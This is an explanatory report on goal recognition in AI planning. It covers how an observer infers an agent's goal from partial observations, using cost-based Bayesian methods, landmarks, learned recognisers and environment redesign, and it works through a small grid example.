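# Goal recognition: how an observer infers an agent's goal from early observations

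## What is goal recognition, and what does the observer know?

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its behaviour, usually before the agent has finished. It is a field of artificial intelligence closely tied to automated planning, which studies how a program (a planner) can find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Psychologists study the same ability in people. In *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, Blaylock (2001) lists uses such as help systems that guess what a computer user wants, tutoring software, and military systems that infer enemy plans from the movements of ships and aircraft.

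*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) begins with the example of an airport surveillance system that detects a person of interest at the terminal entrance. The system has to judge whether the person is heading for a particular boarding gate, so that staff can intercept them. The person buys a paper, uses the bathroom, gets coffee and criss-crosses the terminal. Their destination is obvious once they are standing at the gate, but by then the answer is of little use. The observer has to decide while several gates are still possible, using observations that include a lot of wandering.

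The observer is the person or system that infers the goal, and the observed agent is the person, robot or program it watches. The gates are the candidate goals, which are the goals the observer considers possible. Plan recognition is a broader task in which the observer also infers the steps the agent intends to take to reach its goal. Older papers often use "plan recognition" for both tasks.

### The problem, stated exactly

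Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, gave the definition that most later work follows. A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, they added probabilities to it. In that form a problem has four parts, ⟨P, 𝒢, O, Prob⟩:

- P is the planning domain: the facts that can be true or false, the situation at the start, and the actions open to the agent. Each action has conditions under which the agent can take it, effects, and a cost.
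- 𝒢 is the set of candidate goals, each of them a set of facts that the agent would have to make true.
- O = o₁, …, oₘ is the sequence of observed actions.
- Prob is the prior, the probability that the observer gives to each candidate goal before taking any observation into account.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The solution to a goal recognition problem is a posterior for every candidate goal, which is the goal's probability given the observations. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still uses the 2009 definition of the problem. *GRAIL* (2026) learns from demonstrations how agents pursue each goal and treats the task as classification, mapping a partial sequence of behaviour to a goal label.

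A small grid illustrates each part. Cells are written as (column, row), with columns numbered 0 to 8 and rows numbered 0 to 6 from the bottom. The observed agent starts at (0,0) and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. Goal A is at (4,6) and goal B is at (8,2), 8 moves apart. The shortest route to either goal takes 10 moves, so distance alone gives the observer no reason to favour one. Even an observer who knew the agent's goal could not predict its route, because there are 210 shortest routes to A and 45 to B.

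The observer knows the map, the costs, the start and the list of candidate goals. It does not know the true goal, the rest of the plan, or how much it has missed. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identifies 20 assumptions in work of this kind, many of them unstated. By default, the observer assumes that the agent has a single goal, keeps it throughout, and shares the observer's model of the world, including the costs. That last assumption lets the observer ask what goal it would have if it were acting as the agent does, but the assumption fails easily. A traveller who cannot manage stairs may take the lowest-cost route open to them and still look irrational to an observer whose map gives stairs the same cost as any other corridor. The list of candidate goals may also leave out the true goal, in which case the probabilities will still add up to 1 over the wrong goals.

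### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior. For a goal G and observations O,

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G).

P(G) is the prior. P(O | G), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these observations if the agent is pursuing G. The constant α scales the results so that they sum to 1 over all candidate goals. In words: a goal gains probability to the extent that it made the observed behaviour more likely than its rivals did, starting from how probable it was beforehand. With two goals the constant drops out:

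P(A | O) / P(B | O) = [P(O | A) / P(O | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Suppose the observed moves are twice as likely from an agent heading for A as from one heading for B. With equal priors, the probability of A rises to two thirds. If the observer instead has priors of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, based on experience, the same moves raise the probability of A only to one third, and B remains more likely.

The likelihood is harder to determine than the prior, and Ramírez and Geffner derive it from the costs of plans. In their 2021 paper *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually no method used an informative prior. Designers instead give every goal the same probability, which Meneguzzi and Pereira warn leaves the observer open to deception.

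Unequal priors create a problem when observations arrive one at a time. As Masters and Vered note, papers often don't make clear whether the observer should keep the original prior or replace it after each observation, and the choice can change the result. Suppose two goals, A and B, start out equally likely, the first move favours A two to one, and the next two moves favour neither. An observer who weighs all three moves against the original prior ends with odds of 2 to 1 on A, as does one who updates the prior after each move and weighs only the newest move. But an observer who updates the prior after each move and then weighs the whole sequence again counts the first move three times and ends with odds of 8 to 1.

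### What reaches the observer

Observers rarely see everything, and which observations they miss matters as much as how many. Suppose the agent on the grid walks to A by going two up, two right, two up, two right and two up. It passes through (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) and (4,5) on the way to (4,6). On a map, it is convenient to record each observation as the cell the agent has reached, as Masters and Sardina do.

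One observer sees the agent's first three steps, (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2). All three cells lie on shortest routes to both goals, so the observer can't tell which goal the agent is pursuing. A second observer also sees three steps, but they are scattered along the route at (0,2), (2,4) and (4,5). No shortest route to B goes above row 2, so this observer can be nearly sure the goal is A. Both observers have seen 30 per cent of the plan. A third observer's faulty camera reports (5,2) instead of (1,2). No shortest route to A goes beyond column 4, so the false reading points to B.

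The standard definition covers observed actions scattered through a plan as well as an unbroken run from its start. For Ramírez and Geffner, a plan is compatible with the observations if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with gaps of any size. The plan a, b, c, d, e, a is compatible with the observations b, d, a, but not with b, d, c.

In their 2009 tests, Ramírez and Geffner drew a percentage of the actions at random from an optimal plan. In the navigation problems they kept about two moves out of sixteen, and the exact method cut an average of 11 candidate destinations to two. But those two moves could come from anywhere in the plan, including its last steps, so the result does not show how much an observer can infer from the agent's first two moves, which is what the airport staff need to know.

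Masters and Vered found "noise" used both for false observations and for real behaviour that is less than optimal, and they recommend keeping the word for observations of things that did not happen. In Ramírez and Geffner's "Noisy Walk" example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid reaches one of six goals by a roundabout path, so the "noise" is real behaviour. A method that handles such detours may still fail when a sensor gives false readings. Some authors exclude false readings altogether, as *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) does explicitly.

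In offline recognition, the observer has all the observations before it starts, though they may cover only the agent's first few actions. In online recognition, the observations arrive one at a time and the observer revises its estimate after each, though it may still miss some actions. An observer can use an offline method online by running it again after each observation, but this can take more planner calls. By Meneguzzi and Pereira's formulas, two goals and ten observations would take 40 calls with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, against at most 22 with a method that Vered and Kaminka built for online use.

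### Who is under observation

The same moves can mean different things depending on whether the agent knows that someone is watching. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, traces the usual terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In "keyhole" recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or does not care. In "intended" recognition, the agent cooperates and shapes its behaviour so that the observer will understand it, as a speaker does in conversation by relying on the listener to infer the purpose of a question. Blaylock imagines someone asking a robot whether it has a watch. The question is a request for the time if the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, but it calls for a plain yes if the person is trapped in a burning room and looking for parts to build something with.

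An agent that knows it may be watched may also try to conceal its goal. Surveys call this case obstructed or deceptive, but this report uses the term adversarial recognition. In 2001, Blaylock remarked that very little research existed on it. Twenty years later, Meneguzzi and Pereira published a comparison of methods in which 15 of the 16 entries assumed an unaware agent.

These labels describe what the observer believes about the agent, and the observer can be wrong. An observer who always believes the agent is unaware is called naive in the literature, and most work on deceptive planning has assumed a naive observer.

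### The goal, and what a watcher takes it to be

Suppose the agent on the grid is heading for B but walks straight up to (0,4) before turning right. Someone who has watched those four steps will probably say the goal is A, because the agent is still on a shortest route to A and has already gone two rows too high for B. A system that outputs A at this point has misjudged the goal but correctly predicted what a watcher would believe.

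Masters and Vered distinguish ordinary goal recognition, which infers the agent's goal, from extended goal recognition, which infers what an observer would believe the goal to be, whether or not that belief is true. The best-developed version of extended goal recognition models an observer with predictable human failings. Predicting an observer's belief is useful to a deceiver, and also to a robot that works among people, since they will act on what they think it is doing. By default, researchers assume a competent observer, one who registers every observation it receives and reasons at least as well as the agent does. But if the aim is to predict what a fallible person would believe, a model is in error when it fails to reproduce that person's mistakes.

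### From plan libraries to planners

Early researchers studied human observers. For a system called BELIEVER, published in 1978, Schmidt and colleagues read people descriptions of someone's actions, pausing occasionally to ask what the person was trying to do. According to Blaylock, people gave a single hypothesis, sometimes a sketchy one, and replaced it when later actions ruled it out. Most systems since then have instead kept a list of possible goals and narrowed it as evidence came in.

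Much of the early interest came from research on language. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, wanted question-answering systems to recognise a user's unstated plans in order to give helpful replies. Kautz and Allen formalised the problem in 1986. Their observer had a library of all the plans an agent might follow, and inferred which plans could contain the observed actions.

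Kautz illustrates the method with a library of four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Suppose someone gets a gun. If the library is complete, the observer can deduce that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank, but not which. Then the person goes to a bank. A hunting trip and a separate errand to cash a cheque would explain both actions, but the method assumes the smallest number of plans that fits, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. Kautz recognized that his logic could not express that some plans are more likely than others to begin with. A town may well have more hunters who need cash than bank robbers. Charniak and Goldman, among others, used Bayesian probability to represent these differences in likelihood.

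Somebody still had to write the library, which was a burden because there are practically unlimited ways to get from one place to another in a city or at sea. Even the small grid has 255 optimal routes to its two goals, not counting detours. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a planner that produces plans as needed. They described recognition as "planning in reverse", because a recogniser works from actions to a goal rather than from a goal to actions. Baker and colleagues in cognitive science, and Pattison and Long in planning, independently developed related ideas at about the same time.

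Their test for each candidate goal was whether some lowest-cost plan for it included the observed actions in order. In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves, but only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 if the plan must include the moves already seen, so the test rules out the other two. The test doesn't allow for inefficient actions. If a traveller goes out of the way for a coffee, their route is no longer a lowest-cost route to any gate, so the test rules out every gate. The 2010 version keeps all the candidates and ranks them by probability, using the costs that an unmodified planner returns.

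## How does an observer compute the likely goal from a few actions?

A planner takes a starting situation and a goal as input, but not a record of what an observer has seen. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner worked around this limitation by turning the observations into extra goals. For each observed action, they added a fact to the planning problem that becomes true only when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. Any plan that reaches the original goal and makes these extra facts true must therefore contain the observed actions in order.

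Their test then keeps a candidate goal on the list if the best plan that contains the observations is as good as the best plan of any kind. On the grid, the best plan is the one with the fewest moves. A at (4,6) and B at (8,2) are each 10 moves from the start. Suppose the agent has reached (4,3) in seven moves. It can still reach A in three more, for a total of 10, so A stays on the list. B is five moves away, for a total of 12, so the observer crosses it off.

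If the agent had first stepped right and back again, both totals would be two moves higher and the observer would eliminate A too. For the same reason, the test eliminates all six goals in the "Noisy Walk" example. Ramírez and Geffner's faster approximation is less strict. It steers a quick, suboptimal planner towards the observed actions and keeps the goals whose plans include the most of them. But this count does not measure how many extra actions a plan would need to include the observations it missed.

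*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) applies the encoding to hierarchical task networks, in which an agent uses known methods to break a large task into smaller ones.

### From a yes or no to a probability

In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner replaced the test with a number. The planner now solves two problems for each goal. In one, the plan has to comply with the observations. In the other it must not comply, which means that it leaves out at least one observed action or puts them in a different order. The quantity that matters is the difference between the two costs:

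Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

A low Δ counts in favour of G. To turn it into a likelihood, Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent pursuing G chooses a plan with a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is a positive number. Cheaper plans are then more likely, and β sets how much more. Strictly, the observer should add up the probabilities of all the plans for G that comply with the observations. There are usually far too many, so Ramírez and Geffner keep only the largest term, which belongs to the cheapest complying plan. They do the same for the plans that do not comply, and scale the two results so that they add up to 1. That gives

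P(O | G) = exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

With β = 1, a Δ of 0 gives a likelihood of 0.5 and a Δ of 2 gives 0.12.

Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice for each candidate goal. In their tests with 20 candidate words that a tower of blocks could spell, each recognition problem therefore required solving 40 planning problems. This took 20 to 35 minutes with an optimal planner and less than a minute with a greedy one. However, the true goal was always among the top-ranked goals with the optimal planner, but in at most 73 per cent of the problems with the greedy one.

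E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith (2015), in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, point out that such delays rule the method out for a robot that is trying to assist a person or stay out of their way. Instead of running a planner, they estimate plan costs from a plan graph, a compact record of the facts and actions that could be reachable at each step. To save more time, they use the lowest-cost plan overall in place of the lowest-cost plan that does not comply with the observations.

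### The simpler form, and what β does

With that substitution, the cost difference is how much more it costs to reach the goal by way of the observed actions than by the cheapest plan. Later work often pairs it with a plainer rule:

P(G | O) ∝ exp(−β × cost difference) × P(G).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and stands in for the scaling constant α. With equal priors, the grid gives these values:

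| Agent at | Moves so far | Cost difference, A | Cost difference, B | P(A) if β = 1 | P(A) if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (4,3) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| (4,4) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

At (4,2), both goals are four moves away, so the observer can't tell which one the agent is pursuing. After the agent moves one step up, A scores exp(0) = 1 and B scores exp(−2) = 0.135. With equal priors, the probability of A is then 1/1.135, or 0.88. If the prior for A were only 0.2, the probability would be 0.65. The 2010 likelihood gives 0.81 instead of 0.88, but with equal priors the two rules rank the goals in the same order.

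β is the rate parameter. Each extra unit of cost divides a goal's odds by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 1.1 when β is 0.1. Near zero, the observations hardly move the observer from the prior. A very large β nearly reproduces the 2009 test, provided that at least one goal has a cost difference of zero. The right value also depends on the units: an observer who switches from metres to centimetres has to divide β by 100 to get the same answer. Masters and Sardina used 0.1 in tests on game maps where the average cheapest path cost several hundred units. On the small grid that value would leave the observer close to undecided until the agent had nearly arrived.

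Masters and Sardina also proved that the substitution leaves the cost difference unchanged unless every lowest-cost plan for the goal contains the observations. Ramírez and Geffner had rejected the simpler version because of that case. In their example, an agent can move only horizontally or vertically, and three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and the others off to the left and right. The agent's first move is up. All three goals have a shortest route that begins this way, so the simpler version ranks them equally. But the goal straight ahead has no other shortest route, and avoiding the observed move takes two extra moves. Its Δ is −2, and the original formula ranks it first. Ramírez and Geffner argue that this is correct, since that goal predicts the observation better than the other two.

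The argument is good Bayesian reasoning, but the formula matches it only in this special case. Masters and Sardina redraw the example so that the left-hand goal has two optimal routes and the right-hand goal has 3,003. The agent's path is one of the two, so it should strongly favour the left-hand goal. The formula scores both goals the same because it uses only the best plan for each goal and doesn't account for how many equally good plans there are.

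The tie at (4,2) has the same cause. That cell lies on 15 of the 210 shortest routes to A and 15 of the 45 shortest routes to B. If agents were equally likely to take any shortest route to their goal, the observer should assign B a probability of 0.82. Considering only the shortest plan for each goal makes recognition computationally feasible, but it can discard much of the evidence in open spaces with many equally short routes.

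### Why the route does not matter

Masters and Sardina also proved that, in path-planning, using only the agent's start and current position gives the same ranking of goals as using the whole observed path, a result they call counter-intuitive.

The proof is short. The cost of reaching a goal by way of the observations is the cost of the path so far plus the cost of the cheapest path from the current position n. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. What remains is

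c(n, G) − c(start, G).

At (4,3) this is 3 − 10 = −7 for A and 5 − 10 = −5 for B. B is still 2 worse than A, so under the plainer rule the probability of A is still 0.88. With the 2010 likelihood, which Masters and Sardina used, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities change. Both −7 and −5 give likelihoods close to 1, so the probability of A is 0.501. Masters and Sardina noticed this flattening in their tests and reduced it by adding a large constant to every cost difference.

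With the single-position formula, someone who knows the entrances and gates of an airport can work out the goal probabilities for every spot in the terminal before anybody walks in. On maps made up of rooms, with about five candidate goals per problem, this formula took around three seconds, while the original took about a minute at best and often ran past a three-minute limit.

Now suppose that the agent climbs to (4,5), one move short of A, then turns round and comes back down to (4,3). The cost differences are now 4 for A and 6 for B. The probability of A is therefore 0.88, the same as if the agent had walked straight to (4,3), even though the agent appears to have rejected A. Under the 2010 likelihood, the detour even raises the probability of A, from 0.81 to 0.88.

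The arithmetic is correct under the model. The trip up and back wasted four moves whichever goal the agent had, and all wasted moves count the same. A seems ruled out because we assume that an agent one step from its destination would normally take that step, and that an agent may change its mind. The model includes neither assumption. Masters and Sardina acknowledge a milder version of the problem. One could argue that a person who walks straight towards a gate is more likely to be heading for it than one who has zigzagged between several others, but neither their formula nor the original accounts for this difference.

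The result also requires conditions that navigation meets but most other tasks do not. The observer must be able to work out everything relevant about the agent's situation from its location. A list of actions such as "turn left, walk five metres, turn right" is not even enough to determine that location, since the agent may have done other things in between.

### Other ways to score a goal

Vered and Kaminka's online method, goal mirroring, uses the same two costs but takes their ratio. A goal's score is the cost of its lowest-cost plan divided by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that also contains the observations. At (4,3), A scores 10/10 and B scores 10/12, which normalize to a probability of 0.55 for A. The method has no β to set, and the route now has a small effect. After the excursion to (4,5), the scores are 10/14 and 10/16, and A's probability falls to 0.53.

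The ratio has a larger effect when goals are at different distances. Two wasted moves lower a goal's score to 0.67 on a trip of four moves, but only to 0.98 on a trip of 100, while the cost difference is the same for both trips. Which measure is better depends on whether agents waste effort in fixed amounts or in proportion to the length of the trip. That is an empirical question, and some evidence from human judgements favours the ratio. Goal mirroring still needs a planner call per goal for each new observation, though it reuses the cost of the path so far. Vered and Kaminka save further calls by dropping any goal from which the agent turns away by more than a set angle. This would rule out A when the agent turned back from it, but it could also rule out the true goal of an agent walking round an obstacle. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses this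 kind of comparison. It scores each goal by comparing an optimal plan with one that must contain the observations, then combines the result with explicit priors.

Inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published in 2009, evaluates the agent's steps one at a time. The observer computes how good every action is in every situation for an agent with a given goal, and assumes that the agent is more likely to pick better actions, again with a parameter like β. The observer then multiplies the probabilities of the observed steps to get the likelihood of the observations. Meneguzzi and Pereira say that Ramírez and Geffner borrowed their idea from this work, but Masters and Sardina describe the two approaches as independent.

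Scoring a path move by move can use evidence that a comparison of costs loses. At (4,2), the cost difference gives a tie between goals A and B, but the route the agent took there can favor one of them. Suppose the agent never wastes a move and chooses between equally good moves with equal probability. If it goes up two and then right four, the likelihood of that path is 1/4 under B, because only the first two moves are free choices and after that the only efficient move is to the right. Under A, all six moves are free choices, so the likelihood is 1/64, and B's probability is 0.94. If the agent instead goes right four and then up two, the same reasoning gives likelihoods of 1/16 under A and 1/64 under B, so A's probability is 0.80.

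Inverse planning requires the observer to solve the whole decision problem for each goal, covering every situation the agent might be in. That is easy on a grid with 63 cells, but the number of situations grows very quickly once there are blocks, keys or parcels to keep track of. The observer also has to handle gaps in the observations, because the calculation multiplies together a probability for every step.

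### Counting what the agent cannot avoid

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid both planner calls and assumptions about efficiency. They use landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. Most goals consist of several facts, or sub-goals. For each sub-goal the observer works out what share of its landmarks the agent has achieved, and then takes the average:

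score(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ (landmarks achieved for g / all landmarks for g),

where the sum runs over the sub-goals g of G and |G| is their number. If the observer sees a landmark that can only come after certain others, it counts those as achieved too, which helps when observations are missing.

In one example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. The observer finds what fraction of each sub-goal's landmarks (facts that must be true at some point in any plan to reach it) have been achieved, then averages these fractions to score each word. RED has four sub-goals: R must be clear (1 of 1 landmarks achieved), E must be on D (3 of 3), R must be on E (1 of 3) and D must be on the table (1 of 3). RED's average is 0.66, compared with 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD, so RED is the most likely goal. A second version of the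 score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. It separates RED more clearly from the other two, with 0.58 for RED, 0.42 for BED and 0.44 for SAD.

SAD scores surprisingly well, given that the agent would have to take E off D again to spell it. Once achieved, a landmark stays achieved, so a move that undoes progress towards a goal never lowers that goal's score. A method that compares plan costs would count the extra moves against SAD.

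The method is fast because the observer extracts the landmarks only once per problem. Finding all of them is as hard as planning, so in practice programs find only a subset. Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first, possibly tied, when the observer has seen the complete plan without errors and no candidate goal contains another. The proof doesn't guarantee this after only the first few actions. On an open grid, landmarks are useless until the end, because the agent can go around any cell except the start and the goal. A and B would tie at (4,4) and at every other cell along the way.

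*Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) turns landmark counts into probabilities with Bayes' rule. The likelihood is the share of a goal's landmarks that the observer has seen, and the prior is estimated by counting how often the agent has pursued each goal in earlier episodes. To estimate the prior this way, the observer must be told after each episode whether it recognised the right goal.

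### Recognisers that learn

All of these methods need a model of the agent's possible actions, which a person usually has to write. A trained recogniser learns from examples instead. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, found that neural networks predicted goals more accurately and earlier than a cost-based recogniser on five synthetic benchmarks. But they trained their networks to choose from a fixed set of goals, so the networks had to be retrained for a new set.

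*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) describes GRNet, a program that needs training only once per domain. It takes only the names of the observed actions, in order. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, gives every fact in the domain a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be part of the agent's goal. GRNet then adds the scores of the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total. In a block-stacking example with two facts per goal, one candidate gets 1.000 + 0.017 and the other gets 0.000 + 0.003. Because scores are never negative, an extra fact can't lower a goal's total, which gives long goals an advantage over short ones.

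Chiari and colleagues compared GRNet with the landmark method in six planning domains. GRNet was more accurate in all six and took 0.06 seconds per problem, while the landmark method took 1.16. But GRNet first had to be trained on 55,000 examples for each domain, which the researchers generated with a planner. In one domain, accuracy fell below 40 per cent when they trained it on a fifth of the examples. GRNet also can't handle any fact or action that was missing from its training data.

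GRNet's design does not assume that agents are efficient, but its training and test plans all came from planners, so the tests do not show how accurate it would be on people. A recogniser trained on one planner's output may also learn patterns specific to that planner. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* addresses this part of the problem by using planners that return several different plans for each goal.

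More recent systems try to avoid planners or retraining. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, use reinforcement learning to train networks that represent how to pursue the goals, then measure how well the observed behaviour matches them. The system needs no hand-written model and works where positions and movements are continuous. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, train a network to place sequences of behaviour in an abstract space, with sequences that lead to the same goal close together and others far apart. The observer may need only one example of an agent pursuing a new goal to add it. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats recognition as a series of tasks in which both the goals and the surroundings can change. *GRAIL* learns from demonstrations, so it can pick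 up habits that are wasteful by a planner's standards, provided that the demonstrators share them with the agents it later observes.

### Irrational agents and missing goals

The 2010 method allows for wasted moves but treats them as less likely the more there are. Its single parameter, β, cannot distinguish a careless agent from one with preferences of its own. Suppose again that an agent walks up to (0,4) on its way to B, because it prefers to keep to the left-hand wall. Its full route takes 14 moves. With β = 1, the observer gives A a probability of 0.98, as it does for an efficient agent at (4,4), but here A is the wrong goal. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces A's probability to 0.60, but makes the observer equally unsure about the efficient agent.

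According to Meneguzzi and Pereira's survey, Masters and Sardina later proposed estimating an agent's rationality from its behaviour and adjusting the goal probabilities accordingly. This helps when an agent's path is inefficient for every candidate goal. But the agent by the wall has so far done nothing inefficient for A, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong. Landmarks are safer here, because even a very inefficient agent has to pass them to reach its goal.

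Omitting the agent's true goal from the list of candidates causes a larger error. Suppose the agent is going to a coffee bar at (0,6), which is not on the observer's list, and walks straight up along the wall. When it arrives, the cost difference is 0 for A and 8 for B, so the observer gives A a probability of 0.9997, even though the agent is at its destination, four cells from A. If the list had included the coffee bar, the plainer rule would have given the bar and A a probability of 0.5 each.

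An observer can't detect these cases from the probabilities alone, because they depend only on how the listed goals compare with each other. A gets a probability of 0.88 whether the cost differences are 0 and 2 or 40 and 42. The observer can detect some of these cases by also checking the smallest cost difference. If even the best candidate implies 40 wasted moves, the agent is probably doing something else. The 2009 test has an advantage here because it returns an empty list when no listed goal fits. Neither check would catch the walk to the coffee bar, which lies on a lowest-cost route to A.

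Pereira and colleagues define the problem so that the list of candidate goals always contains the true goal, and Gusmão and colleagues assume that the listed goals cover every possibility. GRNet scores every fact in the domain, including facts that belong to no candidate, so a high score for one of these would suggest an unlisted goal. However, the program does not use those scores when it selects a goal.

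## How early can the goal be known?

An efficient agent on the grid can make six of its ten moves before a comparison of plan costs favours either goal. It can reach (4,2), where A and B are still tied, by moving up and right in any order. The delay comes from the positions of the start and the goals, so a faster planner or a different value of β would not break the tie. An observer who needs an earlier answer may have to change the map.

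### How long an efficient agent can stay ambiguous

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a way to measure this delay before any agent arrives. They call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if an optimal plan for one goal and an optimal plan for another both begin with it. Worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence:

wcd = max { |π| : π begins an optimal plan for G′ and an optimal plan for G″, with G′ ≠ G″ }.

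A high wcd is bad for the observer, despite the name. On the grid, no shortest route to A goes beyond column 4 and no shortest route to B goes above row 2. Shortest routes to the two goals can therefore share at most four moves right and two moves up at the start, so the wcd is 6. Keren and colleagues prove that once the observer has seen more than wcd consecutive actions from the start, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test leaves at most one goal.

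The wcd is an upper limit, and an efficient agent usually reveals its goal sooner. An agent that walks straight up from the start rules out B with its third move. An agent that chooses at random among the 210 shortest routes to A takes 4.7 moves on average to make its third upward move, and only 15 of those routes delay it until the seventh. An agent heading for B takes longer to reveal its goal, 6.1 moves on average, because it has to get past column 4.

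Finding the wcd by listing every shortest route is slow, so Keren and colleagues turned it into one planning problem for each pair of goals. Two imaginary agents start together, one bound for each goal, and each action they take together counts as slightly less than a full action. The joint plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible. The reduction must be small enough that a detour never lowers the total. On the grid, any reduction below 0.1 per shared move works, because the agents can share at most ten moves and any detour adds at least 1. The best plan takes both agents to (4,2) and separates them there. In grid-navigation tests, this method took 0.4 seconds on average, while a step-by-step search of the shared routes took 20.3.

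### Changing the environment

Goal recognition design means changing an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Keren and colleagues do this by removing actions, provided the shortest plan for each goal gets no longer. They look for the designs with the lowest worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the most steps an agent can take before its goal is clear, and among these choose the one that removes the fewest actions. In their airport example, passengers cross a hall to reach domestic flights on one side or international flights on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the wcd is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn as soon as they enter, which reduces the wcd to 0 without lengthening either walk.

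Suppose barriers on the grid allow vertical moves only in columns 0 and 8. The only shortest route left to A goes up column 0 and then right. An agent heading for B can still go up one or two cells in column 0 before turning right, so the wcd is 2. Both trips still take ten moves. This design blocks 42 upward moves, but six well-placed barriers can achieve a lower wcd. Four of them block the moves up from row 0 in columns 1 to 4, and two block the moves right from column 0 in rows 1 and 2. An efficient agent must then start by going up if its goal is A and right if its goal is B, so the wcd is 0.

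Many environments allow no such improvement. Keren and colleagues gave their better search method 30 minutes per problem. It finished on 95 per cent of the grid-navigation problems but lowered the wcd in only 21 per cent, by an average of 3.45 steps. In block-stacking it finished on 63 per cent of the problems and lowered the wcd in 9 per cent, by one step.

A designer may also want to keep an agent's goal hidden. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers both goal transparency and goal privacy. A designer achieves transparency by minimising the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), while privacy requires an environment where an agent's actions fit several goals for as long as possible.

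### A boundary around each goal

Masters and Sardina measure from the goal instead of the start. They define a goal's radius of maximum probability as the cost-distance from the goal within which the standard model always ranks it first. Airport staff worried about one gate could calculate its radius in advance and watch only the area inside it.

Let a be the cost of getting from the start to the goal, b the cost from the start to a rival goal, and c the cost from the goal to the rival. The radius is

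r = (c + a − b) / 2.

The formula follows from the single-position rule, which ranks goals by the cost of reaching them from the agent's current position minus the cost from the start. Take the point on the cheapest path between the two goals where they tie. If it is r from the goal, it is c − r from the rival. A tie means that

r − a = (c − r) − b,

so 2r = c + a − b. With several rivals, the radius is the smallest of the values this gives.

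Both goals are 10 moves from the start and 8 moves from each other, so the radius around A is (8 + 10 − 10)/2 = 4. The cell (4,2) is four moves from each goal, and any cell less than four moves from A favours A. An efficient agent that passes through (4,2) on its way to A first comes within that distance on its seventh move, which matches the wcd of 6.

Outside the radius, there is no guarantee either way. At (0,3), seven moves from A, A already has a probability of 0.88 if β is 1. Distance is measured along the optimal path, so a spot separated from the gate only by a wall may lie outside the radius.

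The coffee bar at (0,6) lies on a shortest route to A, six moves from the start and four from A, so its radius is (4 + 6 − 10)/2 = 0. The standard model can therefore tie the bar with A but never rank it first, even when the bar is on the list of candidates.

### What these measures assume

Both measures treat the candidate goals as equally likely beforehand. Suppose instead that the observer's priors are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With β = 1, A overtakes B one move after the tie at (4,2). With β = 0.1, A never overtakes B, and its probability is still only 0.36 when the agent is standing on A. Keren, Gal and Karpas describe one remedy in a 2020 survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*. Wayllace and colleagues replaced the worst case with an expected case, weighting each goal by its prior.

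The wcd also assumes that agents are efficient, that their actions always succeed, and that the observer sees and remembers all of them. The survey shows that the one-barrier airport design easily fails without these conditions. A passenger who walks four extra steps, on purpose or not, can go all the way to one gate before crossing to the other. If moves succeed only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leave the passenger in a random neighbouring cell, one step to the right no longer identifies the gate. Later versions of the measure allow for such cases, and some designs improve the observer's sensors instead of adding barriers.

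When an agent is within a goal's radius, the model is guaranteed to rank that goal first, however roundabout the agent's path. This doesn't guarantee that the ranking is correct. If an agent passes through A's radius on its way to B, the model will wrongly rank A first.

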